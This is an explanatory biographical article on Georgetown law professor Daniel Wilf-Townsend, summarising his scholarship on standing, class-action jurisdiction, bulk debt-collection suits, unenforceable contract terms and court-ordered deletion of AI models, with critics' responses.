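# Daniel Wilf-Townsend: civil procedure scholar at Georgetown Law

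## Education, litigation practice and the post at Georgetown

Daniel Wilf-Townsend is an associate professor at Georgetown University Law Center in Washington, D.C. His main field is civil procedure, the rules for bringing, running and deciding non-criminal lawsuits. He also writes about consumer protection and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Before teaching, he litigated class actions and constitutional cases at a small public-interest firm, and his early articles addressed legal questions from that work. His later work includes a study of companies that file debt suits in bulk and several articles on how courts should handle AI models and the harms they cause.

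He earned his BA at Yale College, held a Fulbright fellowship at Nanjing University in China, and returned to Yale for a law degree, finishing in 2015. He then clerked for Judge Jeffrey Meyer of the federal trial court in Connecticut and Judge Marsha Berzon of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A law clerk researches legal points and helps a judge draft opinions, usually for about a year. Clerking is a common first step for litigators, and every lawyer at Gupta Wessler, the firm he joined next, has done it, according to the firm's *Recruiting & Alumni* page.

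Wilf-Townsend represented consumers, workers and government bodies at Gupta Wessler, a firm that concentrates on appeals, and by 2019 he was "of counsel" there. According to his contributor profile on the legal blog Take Care, he had a leading role in the suits accusing President Donald Trump of accepting payments that the Constitution's emoluments clauses forbid. He also represented Leandra English, who contested Trump's choice of Mick Mulvaney as acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

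In 2020 he moved to the University of Chicago Law School as a Bigelow Fellow and stayed for two years. The school appoints these fellows as lecturers for one year, renewable once, to teach legal research and writing to first-year students, and it looks for people who show promise as scholars. In August 2022 Georgetown Law (2022) announced him as one of nine new faculty members. He said in the announcement that he "didn't love" civil procedure as a first-year student, but that practice had changed his mind because a precedent won on a procedural point can help people in many other kinds of case.

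### Small claims and large groups

Procedure matters so much in consumer law because the sums are often tiny. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, which governs the files that companies keep and sell on consumers, a person can recover between $100 and $1,000 for a willful violation, according to *Spokeo Inc. v. Robins and the Constitutional Foundations of Statutory Standing* (2015). A federal lawsuit can easily cost more than that. Lawyers call this a negative-value claim, which may be valid but costs more to litigate alone than it could recover. Some statutes reduce the problem by making a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal fees, though the lawyer still carries the risk of losing.

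The usual answer is a class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of a larger group and the result binds everyone in it. *Personal Jurisdictional Limits Over Plaintiff Class Action Claims* (2024) explains that this makes it feasible to bring a suit that one consumer could hardly afford. Class actions are the best-known form of aggregate litigation, which resolves many people's similar claims together.

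A judge must certify a class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. That decision, called class certification, depends largely on how much the members' claims have in common, and also on whether the named plaintiffs will represent the others fairly. Under the D.C. Circuit's *Michael Molock v. Whole Foods Market, Inc* (2020), unnamed members are not parties to the case until certification, and a judgment cannot bind them before then. Both sides therefore fight hard over certification. A company that could easily absorb one $1,000 claim could owe $1 billion if a court certifies a class with a million such claims.

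American law relies heavily on suits of this sort. In private enforcement, the people harmed enforce a statute by suing, while another country might leave enforcement to a government agency. If they cannot sue, or cannot sue together, parts of the statute may go unenforced.

### Who has an injury

*Spokeo v. Robins* concerned standing, the requirement that a person must have suffered an injury to sue in federal court. The Supreme Court bases this requirement on Article III of the Constitution. Thomas Robins said that Spokeo, a website that compiles information about people, had violated the Fair Credit Reporting Act by publishing falsehoods about him. Spokeo replied that the errors made him look better than he was, so they had not harmed him.

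Georgetown Law lists *Spokeo* among the cases that Wilf-Townsend briefed or argued. He also wrote about it, under the name Daniel Townsend, in a short essay for the Stanford Law Review Online soon after the Supreme Court heard argument in November 2015. *Who Should Define Injuries for Article III Standing?* argued that the press had misdescribed the case as a suit by someone who had not been injured. In his view, the dispute was really over who decides what counts as an injury. Spokeo wanted judges to look for some harm beyond the violation of the statute. Wilf-Townsend thought that once Congress had defined an injury, courts should not add a test of their own.

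He gave two reasons why judges should not decide which injuries count. First, many wrongs that the law takes seriously leave no separate trace. The harm of racial discrimination, or of exposing someone's private information, can lie in the act itself. Spokeo's lawyers had to describe the right to vote as a kind of property to fit an old English precedent about a man whom officials had kept from voting. Second, he doubted that anyone could write a usable test. So far the Court had offered only adjectives such as "palpable" and "distinct". If the test is what society regards as harmful, he argued, an act of Congress is already very good evidence of that. He added that Congress can gather facts about complex social harms and move faster than courts, and that it needs the power to define new injuries because so much American policy depends on private enforcement.

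Spokeo's side also argued from the separation of powers that the Constitution makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are executed, and that private suits without real harm would give that job to private citizens. Townsend called this circular. Everyone agrees that injured people may sue other private parties, so the argument must first show that violating a statutory right is not an injury, which was the point in dispute. His reply is strong for someone like Robins, whose own profile was at issue. It is weaker for a statute that would let any member of the public sue over a wrong done to nobody in particular.

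The Supreme Court did not adopt his view. In 2016 it held that an injury must be "concrete", allowed that intangible harms could qualify, and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, which again let Robins proceed. Spokeo asked the justices to take the case again, citing confusion in the lower courts, but they declined. Bilzin Sumberg's *Godiva FACTA Case Alters 11th Circ. View On Standing* (2020) describes the large amount of litigation that followed over the meaning of "concrete harm". One dispute was over whether a single unwanted text message counts as an injury. *What's the Buzz about Standing?* (Aimonetti and Talley, 2020) found that three federal appeals courts held that it does and the Eleventh Circuit held that it does not, a position the Eleventh Circuit abandoned in 2023. The essay's doubt about a workable test has therefore held up fairly well.

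Its main thesis has not. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Court ruled, five to four, that people cannot sue in federal court over a statutory violation alone and must show a harm resembling one that courts have traditionally recognized. The case was a class action by 8,185 people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists or criminals. Only the 1,853 whose files had gone to third parties could recover damages for the false flags. Some judges still prefer the older approach. Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit would drop the separate injury requirement and let anyone with a valid cause of action sue. But he would then look for limits in the president's power to execute the laws, which is close to the argument Townsend had called circular.

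### Where a company can be sued

*Ford Motor Company v. Bandemer*, also on Georgetown's list of his cases, concerned personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a defendant. Courts have general jurisdiction over a company, meaning it can be sued there over anything, in the states where it is "at home", normally where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters. Courts in other states have only specific jurisdiction, so the suit must "arise out of or relate to" the company's dealings with that state.

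Adam Bandemer was a passenger in a Ford Crown Victoria that crashed in Minnesota, and he said the airbag had failed. Ford sold many cars in Minnesota but had first sold this one in North Dakota, so it argued that a Minnesota court had no power over the claim. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected that argument without dissent, in this case and a similar one from Montana. Under the ruling, a company that serves a state's market for a product can expect to face suit there when the product injures a resident, wherever it sold the individual item.

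Bandemer lived in the state where he sued and was injured there. Nationwide class actions raise a harder problem because most of the members live elsewhere. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), more than 600 people from 34 states had sued the drug company in California over its blood thinner Plavix, and the Supreme Court held that California's courts had no jurisdiction over the non-Californians' claims. All the plaintiffs were named. The decision left open whether the same rule applies to class actions, where almost all members are unnamed, but many commentators expected that it would. The defense lawyer James Beck, writing as Bexis (2018), was among those who counted far more early cases for the companies than against them.

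For his 2019 Yale Law Journal Forum essay, *Did Bristol-Myers Squibb Kill the Nationwide Class Action?*, Wilf-Townsend searched Westlaw three times between May and October 2019 for every federal ruling that cited the *Bristol-Myers Squibb* decision and mentioned class actions, class members or class certification. He read all 232 rulings he found and kept the 104 that considered whether the decision affected unnamed class members from other states.

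| District court rulings, June 2017 to September 2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| Court has jurisdiction over unnamed members' claims | 50 |
| Court lacks jurisdiction over them | 14 |
| Court did not decide the point | 40 |

Of the 56 judges who decided the issue, 47 let the class actions go ahead. Eleven of the 14 contrary rulings came from the federal district that includes Chicago, and one judge wrote four of them.

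Part of the disagreement over the numbers came from people counting different things. Wilf-Townsend found general agreement that the 2017 decision covers the named plaintiffs in a class action. The dispute was only about unnamed class members, but some courts had cited rulings about named plaintiffs as if they settled that question. Bexis's count has the same problem. One of the cases he added to his side, about an over-the-counter drug, held that the decision applies to named plaintiffs, which hardly anybody disputed.

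Wilf-Townsend wrote the essay as an advocate, and he disclosed that he had assisted on briefs in cases raising the question. He also thanked Justice Catalyst, which was funding his fellowship at the firm, for supporting an earlier project behind the essay. Catalyst Fellowships' *Danny Wilf-Townsend* describes his work with the group as developing resources for class-action plaintiffs. The essay's appendices set out the search method and list each ruling, so a skeptical reader could redo the count.

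The fact that most trial judges allowed the suits does not prove them right, but Wilf-Townsend complained that the minority had mostly failed to engage with the majority's reasoning. Most judges who allowed the suits stressed that unnamed members do not count as parties for several other purposes, such as deciding whether the two sides come from different states. They also thought that Rule 23 protects a defendant by giving it one coherent case to answer. Judge Laurence Silberman gave the fuller reply in March 2020, in his dissent in the Whole Foods case. The D.C. Circuit majority had avoided the question by holding that Whole Foods could not seek to dismiss unnamed members before certification. Silberman would have decided it in the company's favor. He reasoned that a court exercises power over a defendant on every claim it decides, regardless of who counts as a party, and that the Supreme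 Court had already refused to accept similarity between claims as a substitute for a link to the state. He also thought the plaintiffs could easily have avoided the problem by driving 110 miles to file in Delaware, where Whole Foods is incorporated.

The word "kill" overstates the threat. Even on the strict view, a nationwide class can sue in a company's home state, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a group sympathetic to business defendants, observed. Plaintiffs would lose the choice of court, and filing separate class actions state by state instead costs much more.

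Appeals courts have since ruled mostly in line with his survey. In *All Is Not Lost*, Edelman and Hollywood (2023) count the Third, Sixth and Seventh Circuits as declining to extend the 2017 decision to unnamed class members. The Seventh matters most here because it covers Chicago. Wage cases have gone the other way. In *Provencher v. Bimbo* (2026), the Second Circuit joined five other circuits, including those three, in holding that the limit applies to collective actions under the Fair Labor Standards Act. Workers have to opt in to these actions individually, which makes them much more like the named plaintiffs in the Plavix case. Wilf-Townsend had left these suits out of his survey partly for that reason, and the split fits the distinction he drew between named and unnamed people.

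Wilf-Townsend (2022) made the full argument three years after the survey, in *Class Action Boundaries*, published in the Fordham Law Review. He gave the name "state-border argument" to the companies' position that each unnamed member's claim needs its own connection to the state where the court sits. Its supporters say this plainly follows from a defendant's right to due process. He answers that they have skipped the question of how far that right extends. Courts have often understood due process differently when some people sue on behalf of others, and historically they used such suits to settle disputes that reached beyond their usual territory. Georgetown says that federal trial and appeals courts have cited his scholarship on standing and personal jurisdiction.

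*Labcorp v. Davis* also concerned standing in class actions. Blind patients had sued the laboratory company Labcorp because they could not use its self-service check-in kiosks, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a court may certify a damages class that includes uninjured members. Georgetown lists among Wilf-Townsend's works an amicus brief, a filing by outsiders to a case, dated April 7, 2025, which supported the patients on behalf of legal historians and scholars of representative litigation. The justices heard argument that month, then dismissed the case in June without deciding it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented and would have ruled for Labcorp. The question is still open, and it matters a good deal after *TransUnion* because a class can easily include people whom an error did not concretely harm.

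### Teaching and current research

In his first year at Georgetown, Wilf-Townsend taught civil procedure to first-year students and a course called "Approaches to Consumer Protection". He has since begun teaching about artificial intelligence as well. He now studies how automation affects the creation and resolution of legal disputes. His recent articles include one in the Virginia Law Review on deterring companies from putting unenforceable terms in their contracts.

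He is also an Access to Justice Scholar at the American Bar Foundation, a research institute that studies law and legal institutions. According to the foundation's *Danny Wilf-Townsend* page, his project there concerns bank account garnishment, in which a creditor who has won a judgment collects the money directly from the debtor's account. The creditors here are companies that file large numbers of small claims against consumers. The threat of garnishment underlies much of civil litigation, yet researchers know little about how often creditors use it or whether the laws meant to prevent abuse work.

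## The study of companies that file debt suits in bulk

Wilf-Townsend had already studied these bulk filers in *Assembly-Line Plaintiffs*, which the Harvard Law Review published in 2022. He uses the term "assembly-line plaintiff" for a company that files very large numbers of low-value suits, mostly against people without lawyers. Each claim is as small as those of the consumers he had represented, but the companies file so many that they can sue at a profit.

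### How a bulk debt suit works

A typical case starts with a credit card or medical bill that someone has stopped paying. The lender may sue, or it may sell the account to a debt buyer, which then tries to collect. About half of debt suits in Utah, Minnesota and Michigan have historically been for less than $2,000, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025).

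The company files a complaint and must deliver formal notice of it to the defendant, who usually has a few weeks to answer in writing. Most defendants never answer. Some do not recognize the debt buyer's name, a problem that Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) emphasizes. Others cannot miss work or find child care. Some never learn of the case because the person hired to deliver the papers falsely swore to having done so, a fraud lawyers call "sewer service". Issacharoff and Martin, in *Putting Railroad Justice Back on Track*, cite a survey of about 450 New Yorkers who had called a hotline about debt suits. Around 70% had received no notice or improper notice. Hotline callers are more likely than other defendants to have had trouble, so the rate among all defendants is probably lower.

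When a defendant does not respond, the company asks the court to rule in its favor by default judgment. According to *Default Procedures* (2025), courts often grant these requests with little or no review of the facts, on the theory that an absent defendant has conceded the case. Defendants who do come to court may meet a "coverage" attorney, who stands in for the company's usual lawyer. Rosenbloom (2026), who directs a consumer protection clinic at Harvard, describes passive courts that encourage debtors to talk to the company's lawyer, and wants tighter rules on coverage attorneys.

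With a judgment, the company can call on the state to help it collect by garnishing wages or a bank account and, in some cases, seizing property. Interest and court fees can together exceed the original debt, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020). The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives the example of a grocery worker it calls John, whose creditor sued him for about $1,400 and won by default. The court ordered the store to withhold part of his $16-an-hour pay. He apparently left or lost the job several months later, but the creditor could still pursue his wages at the next one.

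These suits are profitable because companies file so many of them. The average debt is about $1,600 per account, according to a Federal Trade Commission estimate that Issacharoff and Martin cite, which would hardly cover a lawyer's careful work on one case. A company with thousands of nearly identical cases can reuse the same forms and hire lawyers who do little else. One New Jersey lawyer filed more than 69,000 suits in a year. The defendant has no such savings, and a lawyer could easily cost more than the debt. Issacharoff and Martin use the term "asymmetric aggregation" for this arrangement, in which the company gets the efficiencies of a mass case while each defendant has to fight alone.

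### Counting the top filers

Lawyers in these courts knew the pattern well, but few people had measured it. State courts publish little about their caseloads. In its 2020 report, Pew found that 38 states gave no detail on the number of debt cases, and that only two had published any figures on default judgments in such cases for 2018. Wilf-Townsend instead used litigation-analytics tools, which collect court records and let a researcher count cases by party, to identify the ten private parties that filed the most civil cases in each court system. His data went back to 2004 in some places.

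In many of those systems, the ten biggest filers brought between a fifth and a third of all civil cases. *The Democratic (Il)legitimacy of Assembly-Line Litigation* (Steinberg, Shanahan and colleagues, 2022) instead gives their average share as about 23% of *debt* suits. But the abstract of Wilf-Townsend's article refers to all civil litigation, and the other evidence fits that reading. Their share of debt suits alone would be much higher. In Massachusetts in 2019, three companies brought 47% of consumer debt cases, according to the Massachusetts Trial Court.

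In *Decreasing Supply to the Assembly Line of Debt Collection Litigation*, Jiménez (2022) calculated from the article's tables that ten companies filed 549,444 of the 2,964,485 civil cases brought in 19 jurisdictions in 2019, or 18.5%. That is lower than the average of 23%, which is based on each system's own top ten, but the two figures are compatible if she counted the same ten companies everywhere.

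Both figures are probably too low. Wilf-Townsend counted subsidiaries separately, so two American Express banks and several companies owned by the debt buyer Encore appear as different plaintiffs. He also lacked many small-claims records. But the top filers' share of cases varies a good deal from place to place. Issacharoff and Martin's charts show it at around 30% in Oregon in 2020 and less than 5% in Washington State.

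Jiménez calculated from the article's figures that debt collectors and financial firms brought 68% of the top filers' cases in 2004 and 95% in 2020. Their share of all cases grew in 2020, even though the pandemic had closed many courts.

Wilf-Townsend sampled 1,000 recent dockets, the courts' running records of each case, and read them alongside earlier studies. He concluded that state courts had become close to automatic claims processors, moving money from mostly absent defendants to large companies without much scrutiny. Other research supports his finding that most defendants are absent. In a study of 2.2 million California court records, summarized by Public Citizen, 90% of debt cases ended without the defendant taking part. According to The Journalist's Resource, the default judgment rate is about 70% in some jurisdictions, and judgments for defendants are very rare.

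Very few defendants have lawyers. In California, 95 to 99% do not, according to Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation*. The lab's *How State Policies Affect Court Judgments in Debt Collection Lawsuits* examined 190,085 completed cases in four jurisdictions and found that defendants with a lawyer were 91.1% less likely to lose by default. Much of that gap probably exists because defendants who hire a lawyer already know about the case and intend to answer it.

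These figures don't measure how many of the claims were wrong, and nobody knows the error rate because courts seldom check. Many defendants who default do owe the money, and Issacharoff and Martin accept that lenders need some way to collect.

Filings have become more concentrated since then. Pew Charitable Trusts reported in July 2026 that one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019 in the four states with data, and brought 23% of all debt suits there.

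### Three proposed reforms

Wilf-Townsend defines assembly-line litigation as litigation in which a sophisticated company brings many small, similar suits, the defendants are mostly absent and without lawyers, and the courts stay passive. His three reforms correspond roughly to those features.

He would add a surcharge for frequent filers, like the congestion charges some cities impose on drivers. A company that files thousands of cases slows the courts for everyone but pays the same fee per case as a person who files once. If the fee rose with volume, the weakest claims would no longer be worth filing, and courts would have more money to examine the rest. A variant would cap the total number of filings and let companies trade the right to file.

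Jiménez likes the idea of making these companies pay more of what they cost the courts. But she worries that judges would come to depend on a handful of companies for their budgets, and says she has seen how much influence creditors' lawyers already have. Issacharoff and Martin object that the surcharge has little to do with a claim's merit, and that even a company with thousands of claims has a right to have them heard in court. The surcharge would fall on the debtors unless the law stopped companies from passing it on, because courts routinely add their fees to what a losing defendant owes.

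Another proposal would turn common defenses into claims. Suppose a company sues on debts that are too old to enforce. Each defendant has a good defense, but it helps only those who appear and raise it. If suing on an expired debt is itself a legal wrong, one consumer can bring a class action for everyone the company treated the same way. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, under which Wilf-Townsend had litigated, already works like this in some provisions. It is currently weak because a consumer has only one year to sue, the statutory penalty is capped at $1,000, and many consumer contracts forbid class actions. Jiménez would change all three. The approach works best where a company made the same mistake in every case, and helps much less when a defendant has a personal defense, such as having already paid.

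Wilf-Townsend's third and most ambitious reform would have courts investigate as an administrative agency does, by handling similar claims in batches and checking a sample for errors. He suggests thinking of these cases as "petitions from a company to the state" in which the defendant may take part but rarely does, so a judge who waits for two sides to argue will usually hear only one. If the sample contained false statements, the court could examine everything else from that company more closely. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel had earlier proposed a similar system, in which a state agency would audit samples of claims and penalize companies that failed.

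Jiménez thinks the CFPB or a state agency could do much of this work without a redesign of the courts. That approach has had mixed results. In 2015 the CFPB settled with a large debt collector in Virginia over its practices, and in 2023 it accused the company of violating the settlement between 2016 and 2020. A court that checked claims before granting judgment would catch errors earlier, though it would need staff and money that state courts generally lack.

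Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 to help courts check that claims are valid and help consumers understand who is suing them. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, has also approved a Consumer Debt Default Judgments Act, as the blog Credit Slips notes.

### Two responses in the Harvard Law Review Forum

Steinberg, Shanahan and their co-authors Anna Carpenter and Alyx Mark praised the research but doubted that changing how litigation works would be enough. They wanted more attention to race, gender and class, since these cases fall hardest on already disadvantaged people. They also documented widespread fraud by the largest filers and thought Wilf-Townsend had underplayed it.

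The surcharge he proposes would apply equally to false and valid claims. His proposal for an investigating court would deal with fraud better, because sampling is a reasonable way to find forged or careless paperwork. Steinberg and colleagues saw that proposal as a kind of problem-solving court, like the special courts some states run for drug cases, and called it a first step.

In a larger objection that is harder for him to answer, they question whether debt courts have democratic legitimacy at all. They want governments to spend more on the people these suits impoverish, and courts to hear only real disputes between two parties. Wilf-Townsend's three proposals would make judgments more accurate, but people who borrowed to pay for necessities could still lose wages under an accurate judgment. The critics' position is also incomplete, because if courts hear only two-sided disputes, some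 other body has to handle the huge number of debts that nobody contests.

Jiménez agreed with them about social spending, but her main contribution was historical. Wilf-Townsend had written that almost everyone in court had a lawyer in the early 1990s, and that fewer than half of cases now have lawyers on both sides. Jiménez traced the claim about the 1990s to a misreading. A federal survey of 1992 cases had found that only about 6% of contract cases involved someone without a lawyer, and a later report concluded from this that 94% of defendants had one. But under the survey's codebook, people counted as representing themselves only if they took part in the case, and in 51% of the contract cases the defendant had never filed an answer.

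Older studies also describe courts full of uncontested debt suits. In the Mayor's Court of colonial New York, default rates rose from 44% in the 1690s to 69% by the 1750s. Federal prosecutors found that 30% of judgments in one New York court during a period in 1968 rested on sewer service.

In her correction, she rejects the idea that state courts have recently declined. This does not change his main finding, and she says it makes that finding more important. Earlier local studies had found a few dominant companies, but nobody had shown the pattern nationally. In one study, of Dallas in 2007, five plaintiffs brought about 64% of the cases sampled. The history is still a warning for reformers, because this kind of litigation has survived many attempts to fix it.

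Jiménez classed Wilf-Townsend's three reforms as ways to make companies less eager to sue. She wanted instead to reduce the number of debts they can sue on. Under her proposed federal law, an unpaid consumer debt would cease to exist after seven years, counted from 180 days after the default. A payment can restart the clock now but would not under her law, so a court could apply the rule by checking one date. A creditor who won a judgment in time would get seven more years to collect, with no renewal, and anyone who tried to collect afterward would face penalties.

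That simplicity is an advantage over proposals that need judges to investigate. But the law might encourage some suits, since only creditors who sue get the second seven years. Her plan and his are compatible, because a court could audit claims on newer debts while the old ones expired. An investigating court would also be well placed to enforce her deadline when the defendant does not appear.

### Contract terms with no legal force

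People can lose debt suits because they do not use the defenses the law gives them, and unused legal protections can also hurt people without a lawsuit. In *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) considers contract terms that no court would uphold, such as a noncompete clause in a state that bans them. The usual remedy is for a judge to ignore the term, but most contracts never reach a judge, and most people believe they are bound by whatever they signed. An employee may therefore turn down a better job because of a void noncompete clause, or an injured customer may not sue because of a void waiver.

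The company therefore has little reason to leave the term out, since it benefits if people obey the term and is no worse off if someone challenges it. Wilf-Townsend compares this with advertising. A maker of sports equipment can be liable for a false safety claim in an advertisement, but it generally faces no penalty for a contract that falsely says it is not liable for injuries.

He relies on separate studies of leases in Boston and Philadelphia, which each found that more than half of the leases had at least one unenforceable term. He also relies on evidence that such terms change what people do or intend to do. In experiments, void terms affected how tenants expected to act, and a study of workers linked noncompete clauses to longer stays in a job, whether or not the clauses were enforceable. The experiments are better evidence that the terms themselves have an effect, because the study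 of workers shows only a correlation.

He proposes a general ban, with a penalty, on clearly unenforceable terms in contracts that a sophisticated party offers to large numbers of unsophisticated ones. His argument is mostly about cost. A company can pay a lawyer once to check whether a term is valid and spread the expense over thousands of contracts, while customers would each have to pay for the same advice. He also argues from fairness, since people with little money have more legal problems than average and less access to lawyers.

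The proposal would penalize companies only for terms that are clearly unenforceable. Enforceability differs between states, changes over time and often depends on the facts, so a broader penalty could punish companies for honest guesses. But the limit also leaves them free to use doubtful terms. The lease studies raise another problem, because most of those leases were standard forms from commercial publishers or from landlords' and realtors' associations, and a small landlord who buys such a form is not obviously a sophisticated party.

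Maureen Carroll, reviewing the article for Jotwell (2025), found it persuasive and recommended it highly. She wrote that the proposal might look bold at first but later seems quite restrained. She credited Wilf-Townsend with admitting that some void terms do little harm, and that a company may include one for fairly innocent reasons, such as using a single form in every state. On her account, he would have public officials seek fixed damages set by statute, which is notable because he has stressed how much American law depends on private suits. Relying on officials lowers the risk of opportunistic litigation, but they may have other priorities.

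Georgetown Law lists another article, *Redistribution by Default*, as forthcoming in the Georgetown Law Journal. The title suggests that he returns to debt cases and to his 2022 description of courts that transfer assets from absent defendants to large companies.

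## Writing on AI models: deletion, continual learning and legal skill

In *Ordering Model Deletion*, a 2024 paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wilf-Townsend argued that courts and agencies could easily go too far by ordering companies to destroy AI models. The North Carolina Law Review published the full version, *The Deletion Remedy*, in 2025.

He describes his research as about technology and scale, which also fits the debt study, since bulk filers and AI developers both deal with very large numbers of people at once. One project may have led to the other, but that is an inference from these shared themes.

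### Orders to delete a model

To train a model, a company runs large amounts of data through an algorithm that gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The company can then throw the data away and keep the model. If it obtained the data illegally, an order to delete only the data leaves it with much of what it wanted. A model deletion order requires the company to destroy the model too.

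Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, traces the idea to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. The FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users to target ads. It ordered the firm to delete the data and any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from them. In 2021 the photo-storage app Everalbum had to destroy face-recognition models trained on its users' pictures, including pictures that people thought they had erased by closing their accounts. Later orders covered the former Weight Watchers, over children's data, and Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as criminals.

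The FTC did not always require companies to delete their models. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's Alexa recordings, but it let Amazon keep the models it had already built and only restricted how the company could use deleted recordings later. Wilf-Townsend thinks some commentators are wrong to count the case as model deletion.

Others have since asked courts for the same remedy. Texas sought it in a suit against Meta over biometric data. The New York Times, which accuses OpenAI of infringing copyright by training on its articles, asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate them. No court had ruled on model deletion when Wilf-Townsend wrote. No company had challenged the FTC's authority to order deletion, because the agency settles nearly all its privacy cases.

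He sees advantages in model deletion as a remedy. A model can keep causing harm after its training data are deleted. Google researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 memorized pieces of its training data. A model can also infer private facts, such as a health condition, about people who were never in the data. Deletion also spares an agency from working out how large a fine would outweigh the profit from breaking the law.

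Model deletion may help private plaintiffs with standing, the subject of his 2015 essay. Someone who cannot prove a past loss from a privacy violation may still be able to show that the model threatens future harm, which can be enough to seek an order against it.

### The trouble with "in whole or in part"

FTC officials have called the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", after an older remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. Wilf-Townsend thinks the name is misleading. True disgorgement is limited to the net profit from the wrong, and the claimant usually has to offer a reasonable estimate of it. The FTC's deletion orders require no such estimate, and they destroy the asset instead of transferring its value to anyone.

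The distinction may keep the remedy lawful. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the statute the FTC uses to seek injunctions does not let it recover money for past wrongs. A company could argue that this rules out any form of disgorgement. Wilf-Townsend responds that the decision should not affect model deletion, because deletion involves no payment and is forward-looking in that it stops the company from using the model in future.

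His answer is persuasive, but it creates a problem for the FTC. Its officials have defended deletion as a way to take away what companies gained, while its legal authority seems most secure if the purpose is to prevent future harm. A judge who accepted that preventive purpose would want to know what harm the model was still likely to do, and for some models that might be very little.

Wilf-Townsend objects mainly to the phrase "in whole or in part". He calls the result a "no bad bytes" rule, because even a little unlawful training data requires deleting the whole model. The rule was probably fair to Cambridge Analytica, which seems to have built specialized tools mainly from the data it had harvested, but it makes much less sense for a large language model.

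He uses Shakespeare as an example. The complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would account for about one in 11 million. If training on Shakespeare, or even on a single 500-word blog post, had been illegal, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, even though the model could probably write code or translate documents about as well without that text.

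The rule would also distort lawsuits. Anyone with a small claim about training data could threaten a company's most valuable asset, and the company might pay far more than the claim was worth to end the threat. Class certification raises the stakes too, but those stakes depend on how many people have claims, while the threat of deletion depends on the model's value to its owner.

Some supporters of model deletion want it to be severe, because large technology companies have treated fines as a cost of doing business. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a penalty should sometimes exceed the harm, for example when many violators escape detection. Even then, he argues, the penalty should be a multiple of the harm, and a model's value may be unrelated to that harm.

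### A test for judges

No statute specifies when a court should order deletion, so Wilf-Townsend builds a test from the principles of equity, which judges already use to decide whether to grant an injunction. The judge would first estimate roughly how much the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If most of the value comes from that data, deletion is probably appropriate.

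If not, the judge would consider how culpable the company was. A company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly deserves less protection from a harsh remedy than one that trusted a supplier's assurances. The judge would then compare the hardship deletion would cause the company with the harm the plaintiff would suffer if the model were kept, and would consider the interests of others, such as a hospital that might depend on the model.

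Wilf-Townsend compares this to cases about a building that extends slightly onto a neighbor's land. Courts often order the owner to remove the intruding part. But they usually let the building stand and make the owner pay the neighbor instead if the intrusion is small, the builder made an honest mistake and removal would be very expensive.

Finally, the judge would look for a less drastic order. A company could filter the model's output, train the model further to avoid certain answers, or try "machine unlearning", which aims to make a model forget specific information. For copyrighted material, a court might charge a fee each time the model produced something too similar. Wilf-Townsend admits that none of these is fully reliable. Unlearning methods still leave private information exposed and can make the model worse.

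Suppose a photo app promises not to train on its users' pictures, then trains a face-matching model on 20 million images, 18 million of them from those users. Nearly all the model's value comes from breaking that promise, so a judge applying the test could order deletion without further analysis. In a private lawsuit, the company could still save the model by paying the plaintiffs not to enforce the order. Wilf-Townsend thinks that would be reasonable, but he doubts that a public agency could properly make such a deal, so he wants agencies to take extra care before destroying something useful.

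Suppose a company spends $100 million training a chatbot on 10 trillion tokens. Its supplier said all the data were lawful, but a million tokens turn out to be stolen medical notes. The notes make up one ten-millionth of the data, the company acted in good faith, and retraining would be very expensive. If the chatbot never reveals anything from the notes, the judge should refuse deletion and consider damages. If users can get it to reveal a patient's diagnosis, the judge should first check whether a filter or unlearning would stop that. Deletion would be much easier to defend if those measures failed, or if the company had known about the notes from the start.

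The chatbot case also shows two limits of the test. First, one patient's interest can look small next to a $100 million model, even if thousands of patients together would have a strong case. Wilf-Townsend suggests aggregate litigation as the best way to put their combined interests before the judge. Second, if the company had published the model's weights for anyone to download, an order to delete its own copy would do little, because courts generally cannot bind people who were not part of the case.

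### Kaminski, Lee and a more cautious FTC

Margot Kaminski, a scholar of technology law, reviewed the article for Jotwell in September 2025. She praised it but objected to the first step of the test, which is to determine how much of a model's value came from unlawful data. A major attraction of model deletion is that nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation, and she thought this step could bring back the difficulty of doing so.

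Wilf-Townsend had partly anticipated this. He argues that a rough estimate is enough, since a judge can be confident that one novel contributes little to GPT-4 without knowing what GPT-4 is worth. Rough estimates work for very large general models and for narrow ones built from a single source. They work less well when a company fine-tunes a general model (trains it further) on unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend says such cases will need care and that courts already handle difficult valuations in ordinary disgorgement. A judge could sometimes avoid the problem by ordering the company to delete only the fine-tuned version and go back to the general one.

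It would also matter who had to prove the share. Usually only the company knows what it trained on, so a plaintiff with the burden of proof could lose a strong case for lack of records.

Kaminski also found too little in the article about why the FTC had adopted the remedy. The agency used it more often after the *AMG Capital* ruling took away its power to recover money, and she suggested that some commissioners may have been building a replacement. The Cambridge Analytica order came more than a year before that ruling, so the loss of that power could explain why the FTC used model deletion more often, but not why it started.

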